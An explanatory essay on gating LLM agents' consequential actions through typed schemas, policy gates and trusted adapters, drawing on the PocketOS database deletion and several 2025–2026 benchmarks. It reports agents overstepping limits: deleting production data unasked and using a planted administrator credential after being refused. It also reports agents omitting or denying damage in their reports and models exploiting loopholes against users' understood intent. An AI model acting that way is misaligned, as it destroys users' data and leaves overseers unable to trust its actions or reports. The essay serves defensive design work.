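# Typed and machine-checkable interfaces for consequential actions driven by language-model outputs

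## How a model's text becomes an action in the world

A language model produces text. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model proposes, so some of its text leads to an effect, meaning a change outside the model such as a deleted file or a sent payment. Conventional programs have made such changes for decades, but their programmers decided in advance which operation each program would perform and on what. An agent starts from a request in everyday language, which often leaves both unspecified. This ambiguity matters most for consequential actions, whose effects are hard or impossible to reverse, or reach people and systems beyond the requester. A typed, machine-checkable interface allows such effects only through typed actions. A typed action is a structured record that names one operation and its arguments, and ordinary software can inspect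 it before the operation runs.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, an account by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in staging, where developers test changes away from production, the system that customers use, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked for a deletion, but the agent searched for an access token (a secret string that proves a caller's authority to use a service), found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The request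 contained the identifier of a storage volume and an instruction to delete it. The deletion took nine seconds, by Crane's count, and removed both the database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to the rest of Railway's API, the interface through which programs send the provider commands, including deletions. The request required no confirmation, triggered no warning about production data, and was not restricted to staging. Crane reports that both Cursor's standing instructions and his own project's rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unasked. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," he concluded. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues, from an insurance perspective, that a prohibition in a prompt or a policy document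 is not a control boundary if the system still has the tools and credentials to do the prohibited thing.

The parties disagree about the cause. Crane holds that every Railway token carries full powers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Both are partly right. The narrower tokens limit a caller to one workspace, project or environment, so a staging token would presumably have stopped this request. None limits a caller to one kind of operation, such as managing domains; only a separate route for third-party apps offers permissions that specific. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Railway's chief executive, who blamed a "rogue customer AI" and an old API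 endpoint. Deletions through Railway's website took effect after 48 hours, while those through the API took effect at once. Railway has since removed this difference.

The same kind of loss can happen without an agent. Eleven days earlier, in a thread on Railway's forum, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a user reported deleting the wrong volume, which also held production data. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

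Reports also differ on how much data was recovered. Crane's post describes a restoration from a three-month-old backup, with large gaps. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported the same, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the data of recent months. Abdelwahab says that the customer has all of it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message of 27 April in which Crane announces the recovery. The later account is more likely because the founder and the provider agree on the recovery and on little else, though the claim that all the data was recovered comes from Railway.

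The agent's intent is harder to establish. Asked afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, the case combines two faults: over-scope, an action broader or more destructive than the task required, and wrong target, an action on an object other than the one intended. But a model's later account of its own action is weak evidence. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested small open-weight models on nine database engines and compared the agents' reports with the measured damage. In at least one in five damaging trials, the agent left no usable report, usually because it had used up its turns before writing one. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents overlooked or denied the change. The over-scope at PocketOS is clear without the agent's account, because the task did not call for a deletion.

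### From a sentence to an effect

From here on, we use an invented example that is simpler than PocketOS. A cloud account holds three storage volumes. vol-17 belongs to staging, and nobody has used it for three months. vol-18 also belongs to staging and was created first, but a program wrote to it yesterday. vol-22 belongs to production and is named "old-db". The user types "delete the old staging volume" and means vol-17.

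Several components stand between that sentence and a deletion. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates the model, the environment it acts on, the person or institution that delegates the task, and the harness, the software around the model that gives it context, offers it tools and runs its tool calls. The harness sends the model the user's sentence and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model then generates text, which may be prose, such as a remark that vol-17 looks unused, or a tool call, a request to run a named operation with given arguments.

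Anthropic's *How tool use works* is plain about what happens next: the model "never runs anything on its own". In the usual arrangement the reply reaches the developer's application with a marker that it contains a tool call. The application extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model, which may answer with another call. The loop repeats until a reply arrives without one. (For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers do the running.)

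"Delete vol-17" is only a suggestion until the application runs the operation, whether the model writes it as a sentence or a structured record, and the harness can discard it without consequence. It becomes a command when a line of code passes the arguments to the storage service with a valid credential. The service cannot detect what produced the request. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API treated the PocketOS request as it would have treated one from a deployment script.

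A harness that runs every tool call on arrival treats the model's output as authorisation. Leung and colleagues write that agentic AI "collapses advice, authorization, and execution". In an office, different people often handle these steps. For example, a clerk drafts a payment, a manager signs it and a bank sends it. The code that turns advice into a command is also the natural place to separate the steps again, provided the software there can identify the requested action.

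The harness often has little information about what a call will do. The command that Crane reproduces is a line of shell text, which programmers use to give instructions to an operating system. Coding agents commonly have a general tool that accepts any such line, and the deletion probably went through one. The harness then receives a valid call whose only argument is a string, with the operation and the volume's identifier somewhere inside it.

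### Types, schemas and machine checks

A type is the set of values that a field may hold. If the type of the field "environment" has two members, staging and production, the field cannot hold "old" or "staging, I think". OpenAI's *Function calling* gives the example of a weather tool whose units field accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit".

A schema is the machine-readable definition of a whole record: which fields it has, the type of each, which of them must be present, and whether others may appear. For the deletion of a volume it could look like this:

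```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "operation":   {"enum": ["delete_volume"]},
    "volume":      {"type": "string", "pattern": "^vol-[0-9]+$"},
    "environment": {"enum": ["staging", "production"]}
  },
  "required": ["operation", "volume", "environment"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A record that names the operation `delete_volume`, the volume `vol-17` and the environment `staging` satisfies this schema. The user's sentence cannot satisfy it, whatever the context, so someone or something must first choose a volume. That choice then appears in its own field.

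A machine check is a test that ordinary software applies to the record without using a model. One such test looks up the volume in the account's inventory and blocks the deletion unless the volume is listed under staging. Suppose the model enters vol-22 and wrongly labels it "staging" because of its name, "old-db". The schema accepts the record because both values have the right form. The lookup shows that vol-22 is a production volume, so the software blocks the deletion. The test catches the error because it relies on the inventory rather than the model's description of the volume.

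Where the check runs matters as much. Railway's documentation for its command-line tool describes a simple machine check that blocks the command for deleting files on a volume when an AI agent invokes it. The PocketOS agent, however, sent its request straight to the API, and a check inside the command-line tool can't block requests that bypass the tool.

According to Zhu and Cai, a service that receives a typed call can authenticate the caller, validate the schema, record the request, and return structured state. But a poorly designed type can still allow contradictory calls. OpenAI's guide warns against giving a light switch separate true-or-false fields for "on" and "off", because a call could then set both to true.

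### What a valid record does not establish

Three claims about a tool call are easy to run together: that it parses, that policy permits it, and that it is the action the user intended. To say that the output parses is to say that the record satisfies the schema. Vendors can now largely promise this much. With the strict setting on and a supported schema, OpenAI states, the arguments a model generates will adhere to the schema that the developer supplied. Permission depends on policy, the written rules about who may do what to which object. Intention depends on the user. Take a policy under which the agent may delete staging volumes and no others:

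| Volume named in the record | Parses | Permitted | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| vol-17 | yes | yes | yes |
| vol-18 | yes | yes | no |
| vol-22 | yes | no | no |
| "the old one" | no | no | no |

The problem row is vol-18. Its record is well formed and breaks no rule, and "old" is a fair description because the volume was created first, but deleting it would destroy data that was in use yesterday. Zhu and Cai point out more generally that when a benchmark scores a tool call by comparing it with a reference answer, a match does not show that anyone authorised the action or that the desired final state came about.

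Both sorts of gap appear in trials by Kaya and colleagues, who cut the agents' database permissions down to what each vendor recommends for an application. The loss of original data hardly changed on four of the engines (PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse). Between a third and a little over half of that loss came from deletions specified by an instruction planted in the data. The reduced permissions allowed those deletions, as an application's permissions often must.

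On Valkey, a key-value store, 23 of the 57 trials with data loss under default settings involved a command that empties the current database. The agents meant to empty staging, but the command does not name a database, and every new connection starts in database 0, which held production in this set-up. The researchers point out that their layout contributed to the figure, and the rates for such small models are weak evidence about larger ones, but the mechanism would be the same for any model. Each of those commands was valid and within the agent's permissions, and its target depended on a setting that its text did not include. A typed action with a required database field would have required the agent to name its target, which software could then have compared with the task.

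### Propose, decide, execute

The remedy divides the work among the model, a gate and a trusted adapter. The model reads the user's language and any other context it has, then proposes a typed action. The gate is ordinary software that checks each proposed action against the policy and allows or denies it before it runs. The adapter is a small program that executes the allowed actions by translating each into the request that the service expects. Only the adapter holds the credential for the service, and it accepts only actions that have passed the gate.

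If PocketOS had worked this way, an adapter would have held the domain token and offered only two operations, adding a domain and removing one. The agent could have proposed deleting a volume, but the adapter would have had no such operation to run. The drawback is that someone has to write a schema, a rule and an adapter for every operation the agent is to have, while an agent with a general shell can do many things for which nobody has written them.

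The arrangement also fails if the agent can cause the same effect another way, such as by using a credential that bypasses the gate. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's credential in an application table and restricted the agents' own permissions. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent read the credential and used it, mostly after the database had denied it a request. Agents rarely came across the credential, but one model, Qwen3.5-9B, came across it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them.

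Even with every other path closed, the gate in the invented account will allow the deletion of vol-18 as well as vol-17, because both are staging volumes and the policy permits deleting either. What the user meant by "old" distinguishes the two, but the record has no field for it.

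## How plain-language instructions leave the action open

"Old" is the most obvious gap in the instruction "delete the old staging volume", but not the only one. An instruction can be ambiguous, lack a detail, or depend on the context in which someone gives it, and each of these gaps needs a different repair.

### Several readings, missing details, shifting settings

An instruction is ambiguous when it has more than one reading. "Old" can mean created first, which refers to vol-18, or no longer in use, which refers to vol-17. The grammar is ambiguous too, since the user may want the old volume in staging or the volume that belonged to an old staging environment. Each reading is complete, so fixing the ambiguity means choosing one of them.

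An instruction is underspecified when it lacks a detail that the action needs. For example, a user who asks to delete a volume may not say whether to take a final snapshot first or whether to delete the backups too. At PocketOS, deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Interpreting the request differently doesn't supply the missing details, so either someone adds them or the software uses a default.

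An instruction is context-sensitive when the same words refer to different things in different settings. Suppose the agent deletes vol-17 today and the user saves the instruction for reuse. Next month, the same words match only vol-18, whose data is still in use. Formal commands can have this problem too. The Valkey command that empties the current database is unambiguous and complete, but its target depends on the connection. The fix is to record the setting along with the words, or to replace the words with an identifier that always refers to the same thing.

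### Why people leave things out

People omit details because omission usually works. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, draw on linguistics research that treats ambiguity as a way to save effort, since speakers don't need to spell out what is already clear from context. If a colleague has just complained about paying for vol-17, they will know which volume you mean by "delete the old staging volume".

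One proposed "ladder of specification" ranks utterances by how fully they specify what the speaker wants. At the top is overspecification, which adds more than the listener needs ("a cat, not a dog"). Next is full specification, such as program code or an exact colour value. Below that is pragmatic underspecification, where the speaker wants something in particular and relies on the listener to work it out. This includes delegation, as when a manager tells an engineer to "handle the deployment" and trusts the engineer's judgement, and preferences that the speaker discovers only on seeing the result. At the bottom is indifference, where the speaker will accept any outcome.

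Users may leave out a detail because they don't care about it or because they rely on the agent to get it right, and the agent can't tell which from the text alone. The user in the invented account probably does not care at what minute the deletion happens but cares a great deal which volume is deleted, and the instruction contains neither a time nor an identifier. A colleague knows from experience which of the two is safe to guess, but a model has to infer this from the context the harness provides.

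### When the target grows vague

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when an instruction leaves the action open. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 task families from DevOps, the combined work of developing software and running it. Typical tasks are deleting stale code branches, rolling back a release on staging and silencing a known alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a published vulnerability or a tool's own documentation. The destructive data tasks, for instance, are based on GitLab's deletion of its production database in 2017.

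For every family the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand, then derived 31 others from it by swapping phrases in and out. The wording varies along three axes:

- Intent clarity has four levels, from a plainly stated action to wording that strips out the context and adds hints of a production system.
- Target certainty has four levels, from a unique, fully qualified name to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several candidates.
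- Blast radius, meaning how far a mistake would spread, has two levels: a contained setting, and a shared or production one where nobody can undo the damage.

That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 instructions per family and 2,208 in all. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, so any systematic difference in behaviour comes from the wording. The axes correspond to the action, object and environment that a standard access-control model from NIST, the US standards agency, requires for a decision. The schema for deleting a volume has a field for each.

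A hand-written program, the oracle, scores each run. It checks the command logs and the environment before and after the run against a list of objects the agent should change and a list of objects it must leave alone. It ignores what the agent claims to have done. A run is a safe success only if the agent performed the intended action, touched no wrong target and stayed within scope. A run can count as both wrong-target and over-scope.

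The researchers tested five configurations in isolated containers with confirmation switched off: the OpenCode harness with Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4; Claude Code with Haiku 4.5; and OpenAI's Codex with Codex-5.1-mini. The table gives pooled results for the clearest and vaguest wording on each axis. The last three columns are percentages of the runs in which the agent acted.

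| Wording | Agent acted (% of runs) | Safe success | Wrong target | Over-scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target named uniquely | 70.9 | 67.9 | 9.6 | 31.4 |
| Target vaguest | 59.5 | 8.6 | 75.1 | 87.0 |
| Intent explicit | 72.3 | 50.9 | 31.9 | 47.3 |
| Intent vaguest | 58.5 | 29.4 | 50.4 | 66.3 |
| Contained setting | 65.5 | 42.4 | 37.3 | 54.9 |
| Shared or production setting | 64.0 | 43.0 | 37.6 | 54.3 |

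Vague targets hurt results the most. Among runs that acted, safe success fell from 67.9% to 8.6% and wrong targets rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Part of that fall comes from the test's design. At the vaguest level, several objects fit the instruction but the oracle accepts only one, so an agent that acts on the wording alone can only be right by luck. Agents still acted in 59.5% of those runs, which is more informative than the fall in safe success. Even when the target was uniquely named, 31.4% of the runs that acted went beyond the necessary scope.

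Agents acted almost as often when the stakes were higher, in 64.0% of runs in a shared or production setting compared with 65.5% in a contained one. Blast radius is a weaker manipulation than the others because it has only two levels, and it changes how the instruction describes the stakes rather than the system itself. Still, the effect was small in every configuration, so these results give little support for a harness that relies on the model to be more careful around production.

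The paper's abstract reports that 55.8–67.8% of runs violated at least one boundary, but this range counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the figure is 27.0–46.3%. The choice of denominator changes how the models rank. DeepSeek-v4, which acted in 83.0% of runs, had the highest violation rate across all runs (46.3%) but the lowest among runs in which the agent acted (55.8%). It also had the highest rate of safe success across all runs (36.8%).

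Agents that held back rarely refused outright. Haiku 4.5 often asked the user a question instead, in 38.3% of all runs under OpenCode and 44.5% under Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Agents asked more often when the target was vaguer, but not when the stakes were higher. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent something specific to ask about, while a warning of danger does not.

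Over-scope also varied with the kind of system. It occurred in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs when the task was to change one bounded object, such as a branch, an issue or a build file. On the controls that govern a running system, it rose to 59.8% for deployment and traffic and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Deleting vol-17 changes only that volume, but shortening the retention period for old staging data may involve a setting that governs every volume in the account, so naming the target correctly does not limit the effect to it.

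This contrast is weaker evidence than the comparison of wordings, because it compares different tasks rather than different versions of one task. The 77.2% figure is particularly uncertain because the paper lists seven task families for that category in one place but gives the number as three in another.

These rates don't predict how often a company's agent will go wrong, because the containers simplified real systems, nobody could stop an action, and Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models whose makers have since released stronger ones. The effect of target wording is more likely than the absolute rates to hold for such an agent, because a stronger model has no more information about which of several matching objects the user meant, unless the environment supplies it.

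### Limits that nobody mentioned

An instruction can name its target exactly and still omit a limit on the action. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 48 tasks, such as summarising sales or scheduling a meeting, adapted from two existing benchmarks. Each task has one complete version and six degraded versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The context is the inputs and sources the agent should use, and the constraints are what it may access and what it must preserve.

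Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. "Completion" requires the right outputs and workflow steps, "compliance" requires that the agent's recorded actions broke no constraint, and "success" requires both. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success | Agent asked for clarification | Estimated success with answers |
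|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

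On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context lowered it by 51.3 points and raised token use the most. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance by 73.0 points.

A user who sees only the finished work would not notice what the model opened while producing it. In one task, a report on access logs, DeepSeek's larger model produced twelve identical files across two harnesses and two versions of the instructions, but in some of those runs it had also opened internal metadata and secret material.

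The compliance figures measure every version of a task against the full set of constraints, including any the agent never received. In the complete version of the meeting task, the request forbids access to protected profiles, and a tool's description warns that the "readiness profile" exposes private data and is not needed. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warning, and tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that appears useful. An agent that opens the profile in this version has followed its instructions, but the evaluator still records a violation, so the 0.0% success rate is not evidence of disobedience.

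Compliance depended heavily on the wording. Agents kept to the limits in 98.7% of runs when the prompt stated them, but did not infer them from the tools' names or the nature of the data once they were removed. The ambiguous version, where compliance was 46.6%, is somewhat better evidence of judgement because it keeps a ban on clearly secret material. But in the meeting example, the tool's description no longer marks the profile as private, so an agent could open it in good faith. The gate enforces a limit in its policy even when someone leaves that limit out of the prompt.

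The results on unclear goals are compatible with the finding that agents guess, even though 80.0% of runs with a missing goal ended with the work unfinished and no constraint broken. Huang and colleagues' evaluator counts a run as unfinished when the agent does the wrong piece of work, whereas UnderSpecBench checks for damage. In one configuration that Huang and colleagues examined closely, the Codex harness with GLM-5.3, agents with an ambiguous goal called tools belonging to some alternative goal in 72.8% of runs, so there, at least, some of the apparent failure to act was guessing at a different task.

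Huang and colleagues also estimate how much of the lost success agents could recover through clarification. Agents received no answers to their questions, so the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked one with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. They left all other runs unchanged. By this estimate, success rises by 24.1 points when the goal is missing, by 6.6 to 9.6 points when the goal is ambiguous or the context is unclear, and by little more than 3 points when the constraints are unclear.

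Where constraints were missing and the agent asked, the estimate recovers 64.8% of runs. The gain for constraints is small because agents asked in only 4.9% of runs, and their questions covered 4.2% of the recoverable failures. Agents probably asked so rarely because they did not know the rule existed, which resembles Ji and colleagues' explanation for the stakes. The estimate is also generous, since it assumes each question gets a full answer and ignores any violation the agent committed before asking.

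Success on clear instructions was a poor predictor of success on degraded ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and its sibling Luna had the highest success with complete information but came fourth and fifth of the five models on the degraded versions. The harness also affected success, but the direction varied by model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised one DeepSeek model's success by 8.6 points and lowered Sol's by 8.1.

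Both benchmarks degrade the information that reaches the agent and keep the intended task fixed. Neither directly tests context-sensitivity, where the words stay the same but the setting changes, as with the saved sentence that later fits vol-18. Ji and colleagues leave ambiguity about time and environment to later versions.

### Understanding the request and acting on another reading

A model can understand an instruction and still take the wrong action. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a goal that conflicted with the user's. The prompt told the model to keep as many objects (such as gold rings or pencils) as it could, but to comply with requests. The user then asked for "some". A single object satisfies the literal request, but someone who asks for "some" almost certainly wants more than one.

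The researchers separately asked the models which of the two the user wanted. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct chose "more than one" every time but still gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials. It tended to do so whether it had 10 objects or 10,000, and regardless of their value. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, while the Qwen models generally gave more.

A second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", whose outcome depends on where the reader puts the brackets. The models had to apply such a rule to a tax bill or a card game and were given an incentive to prefer one outcome. Claude 3.7 Sonnet shifted its reading towards the favourable outcome more than the other commercial models did, though far from always. The tax results are hard to interpret because many models predicted that the government would prefer a lower payment, so they may have perceived no conflict. The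 card game showed a similar pattern without that problem.

In the invented account, the same ambiguity could lead to the wrong volumes being deleted if a standing rule were to delete those that are "in staging and unused or over 90 days old". This could mean that a volume must be in staging and either unused or over 90 days old. It could also mean that any volume over 90 days old qualifies, which could include vol-22, the production database.

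The experiments show that a model can correctly predict what the user means and still not take the matching action. They don't show that agents develop hidden goals, because the researchers supplied the competing goal. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. But deployed agents often do have a company's standing instructions alongside a user's request, and an instruction to cut storage costs could lead an agent to interpret "old" broadly. A typed action would not prevent such a mismatch by itself, because a schema with a field for the number of objects would still accept 1 when the user asked for "some".

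### Ordinary requests that end in harm

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, looked for harm from ordinary requests, with no competing goal or attacker. They studied computer-use agents, which operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Their system, AutoElicit, starts from everyday tasks in an existing benchmark. One model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during a task and slightly rewords the request to make that harm more likely. If the agent completes the reworded task safely, AutoElicit revises the wording and tries again, up to ten times. Other models check that the request still looks like something a user would type and can still be interpreted safely.

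In one case, the user wanted an account with restricted access to a machine, which required changing the settings of SSH, a program for remote login. The agent turned on password login for every account on the machine instead of just that one, which weakened the security the user was trying to set up. This is the kind of over-scope that Ji and colleagues found on shared controls.

With Claude Haiku 4.5, the search found a harmful wording for 72.5% of its starting points among operating-system tasks and 60.8% among tasks that spanned several applications. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5, on smaller samples, were 85.0% and 86.7%. Because the search keeps trying wordings until one causes harm, these rates do not measure how often everyday requests cause harm. AutoElicit's own evaluator rated most of the harms low or medium. People who checked a sample of the cases it flagged as harmful confirmed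 79.5% of them.

The wordings caused harm across different models. Jones and colleagues gave 117 human-verified wordings to seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the wordings caused harm at least once. Vague requests to clean up were one recurring pattern, and they led agents to delete too much. "Tidy up staging" would be such a request, and it does not mark vol-18 as off limits.

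### Natural language against formal language

Wagner and colleagues argue for mixing natural language with programming languages. Although plain language leaves much open, they reject the idea of no longer using it for commands. They also reject the opposite view, popular in the software industry, that natural language will replace programming languages altogether. As an example of that view, they quote Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who says that the new programming language "is called human".

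Their main argument is a theorem about length. Suppose a user has a particular output in mind. Let H be the number of bits it takes to single that output out from all the possible ones, and σ (sigma) the number of bits the result has to get right for the user to accept it. A formal description fixes everything, whether or not the user cares, so it costs H + R, where R is the redundancy of the formal language. A description in natural language can leave things out, but it pays a "translation gap" Δ (delta), the extra cost of describing a narrow subject in a language that has to serve for every subject. It costs at least σ + Δ. Natural language can therefore be shorter only while

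σ < H + R − Δ

and above that threshold the formal description is at least as short. Pictures make the point vivid. "A cat" is a fine description if any cat will do. To pick out one exact image of 250 by 250 pixels from all the possible ones would take about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel.

The theorem is weaker than it looks. The translation gap is defined as the extra description needed to specify an output completely, but the proof counts the whole gap no matter how little the sentence conveys. Taken literally, the full gap would apply even to a user who would accept any output. The conclusion still holds for tasks that require an exact result, but the precise threshold does not.

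It also depends on a formal language with little redundancy. Since σ cannot exceed H, the threshold has no effect unless R is smaller than Δ, as Wagner and colleagues acknowledge. Tool calls may well be too redundant to meet that condition. "Delete the old staging volume" has 29 characters, while the typed action for vol-17 has 71, even when written as compactly as JSON allows.

Length is the wrong measure for a consequential action because the theorem doesn't account for the harm of deleting the wrong volume. The model can write the typed action, so the user can keep the convenience of natural language.

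A better argument starts from the data processing inequality, a standard result that Wagner and colleagues use to prove their theorem. It means that when information passes through a chain of steps, no later step can contain more information about the original than an earlier one. So if a model derives a typed action from a sentence alone, the action cannot contain more information about the user's intention than the sentence does.

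If each of the three volumes is equally likely to be the one the user means, identifying it takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The word "staging" rules out vol-22 and leaves two candidates, so one bit is still missing. Translating the instruction into JSON shows which volume the model selected but adds no information about which one the user meant.

The missing bit of information has to come from outside the sentence, whether from the inventory, the activity log, an earlier conversation or the user's answer to a question. Optimists about natural language are right that better models will make better use of these sources. The activity log is good evidence for choosing vol-17, but it would lead a model to the wrong volume if the user had meant the one created first.

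Wagner and colleagues' case for mixing the languages applies well here, because each part of a request can take the form that suits it. "Delete vol-17, we stopped using it in July" is an ordinary sentence with one formal element, the identifier, where a mistake would be serious. Ji and colleagues likewise call naming the exact resource the easiest measure a user can take. But the user has to know the identifier, and many people ask an agent to delete "the old one" because they don't know it.

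## Choosing which actions to type and writing the types

If users don't know the identifier of the thing they want changed, the interface has to identify it precisely. Each typed operation needs its own schema, rule and adapter, so the first step is to decide which operations to type.

### Taking an inventory of effects

The inventory should list what the agent can change rather than which tools it has, because one tool, such as a shell, can have many effects, and several tools can cause the same effect. Credentials are a good starting point because they limit what the agent can change. At PocketOS, a list of intended uses would have described the token as a way to manage web domains and missed that it could also delete volumes.

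For each effect, someone then has to judge whether it can be reversed, how far it reaches and what a mistake would cost. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, supplied a distinction that still works for reversibility. Jim Gray, who worked for the computer maker Tandem, was concerned with transactions, groups of changes that must all happen or all fail. If one fails halfway, the system has to know what to do about the steps already taken. He sorted actions into three classes:

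- An unprotected action needs no undoing, such as writing to a temporary file.
- A protected action is one that the system can undo and must undo if the transaction fails, such as changing a database record.
- A real action is one that nobody can undo, such as dispensing cash.

In Gray's example, Theseus could use his string to undo his entry into the Labyrinth, but killing the Minotaur was a "real" action, which cannot be undone. A system should therefore hold back a real action until the transaction commits and its outcome is final. After that, only a "compensating" transaction can correct a mistake. For example, an employer who has underpaid someone can send the difference. Real actions are the first candidates for typing, because a check that runs afterwards cannot prevent the loss.

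The same operation can fall into different classes on different systems. When Railway delayed deletions only on its website, a deletion made there could be undone for two days, but one made through the API took effect immediately. Adding a delay may take less work than designing a type, and it also helps when the type is wrong.

A protected action also depends on records that survive the failure. Gray recommends keeping them on several devices that fail independently. PocketOS stored its backups in the volume they were meant to protect, so they could be lost along with it.

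Reversibility isn't the only test. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, but Zhu and Cai point out that a read can disclose sensitive material to the model. An inventory for the company in our invented example might look like this:

| Effect | Reversibility | Reach | Cost of a mistake | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a scratch file | Unprotected | One task | Almost none | General tool |
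| Edit code on a branch | Protected by version control | One team | Some lost time | General tool |
| Shorten the retention period for staging backups | Protected until old backups expire, then real | Every staging volume | Lost test data | Typed action |
| Delete a staging volume | Real, unless the provider delays it | One team | Days of work | Typed action |
| Pay a supplier | Real, since a refund needs the supplier's help | Outside the company | Up to the amount paid | Typed action |
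| Delete a production volume | Real, unless the provider delays it | Every customer | Possibly the business | Not available to the agent |

The inventory should include the consequences of each effect. For example, anyone can change the retention period back, but doing so does not restore a backup that has already expired. Effects should count as consequential until someone classifies them.

### What a tool's annotations are worth

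The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, has a small vocabulary for this kind of classification. MCP is an open standard through which services, called servers, offer tools to the applications that run models, called clients. In a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, its maintainers describe four true-or-false annotations that a server can attach to a tool:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed when absent |
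|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as web pages | True |

A client could skip the confirmation prompt for a read-only tool, show a warning before a destructive one, and retry an idempotent one after a failure. The default values are deliberately pessimistic, though the maintainers say that some clients follow them more strictly than others.

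A tool can be both destructive and idempotent. The documentation for the MCP toolkit of Nuxt, a web framework, gives deletion as an example, because deleting a record twice has the same result as deleting it once. That holds only if the call names a fixed object. If a tool deleted "the oldest staging volume", the first call in the invented account would delete vol-18, and a retry after a lost reply would delete vol-17.

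While the annotations were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification defines every annotation as a hint, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

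Nothing connects an annotation to the code that runs, so it can't guarantee what a tool does. A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. The Model Context Protocol maintainers distinguish hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them. Enforcement can come from authorisation, sandboxing (running software in a closed-off environment) or network controls.

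Developers can also mislabel tools without meaning to. Nuxt labels its example of a tool that updates a record "not destructive". But the protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and an update that overwrites a supplier's bank details destroys the old details. None of the four annotations records whether an effect is reversible, so a tool that moves a file to the bin can carry the same label as one that erases it.

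An annotation also applies to a whole tool rather than a single call. One of the specification's examples, `execute_sql`, runs any database query. One query might read a table while another deletes it, so a truthful label has to describe the worst case. The client must then either interrupt the user for harmless queries too or ignore the label. A narrow tool has only one kind of effect, so its label can be accurate for every call. Annotations can serve as a first draft of the inventory, but the people who run the harness should assign the final classes and keep them where a server can't alter them.

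### Rules for writing the types

Programmers say that a good type should "make illegal states unrepresentable". They usually credit the slogan to Yaron Minsky of the trading firm Jane Street, who used it around 2010 when teaching the programming language OCaml. It means defining data so that nobody can write a contradictory or forbidden value, and therefore nobody has to remember to check for one.

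The simplest use of types is to restrict a field to a closed list of values. In the sketches below, a field's type follows the colon, a vertical bar separates permitted values, and a question mark marks an optional field.

```
before  change_volume(action: string, new_size_gb?: number)
after   change_volume(action: "delete" | "resize", new_size_gb?: number)
better  delete_volume()
        resize_volume(new_size_gb: number)
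```

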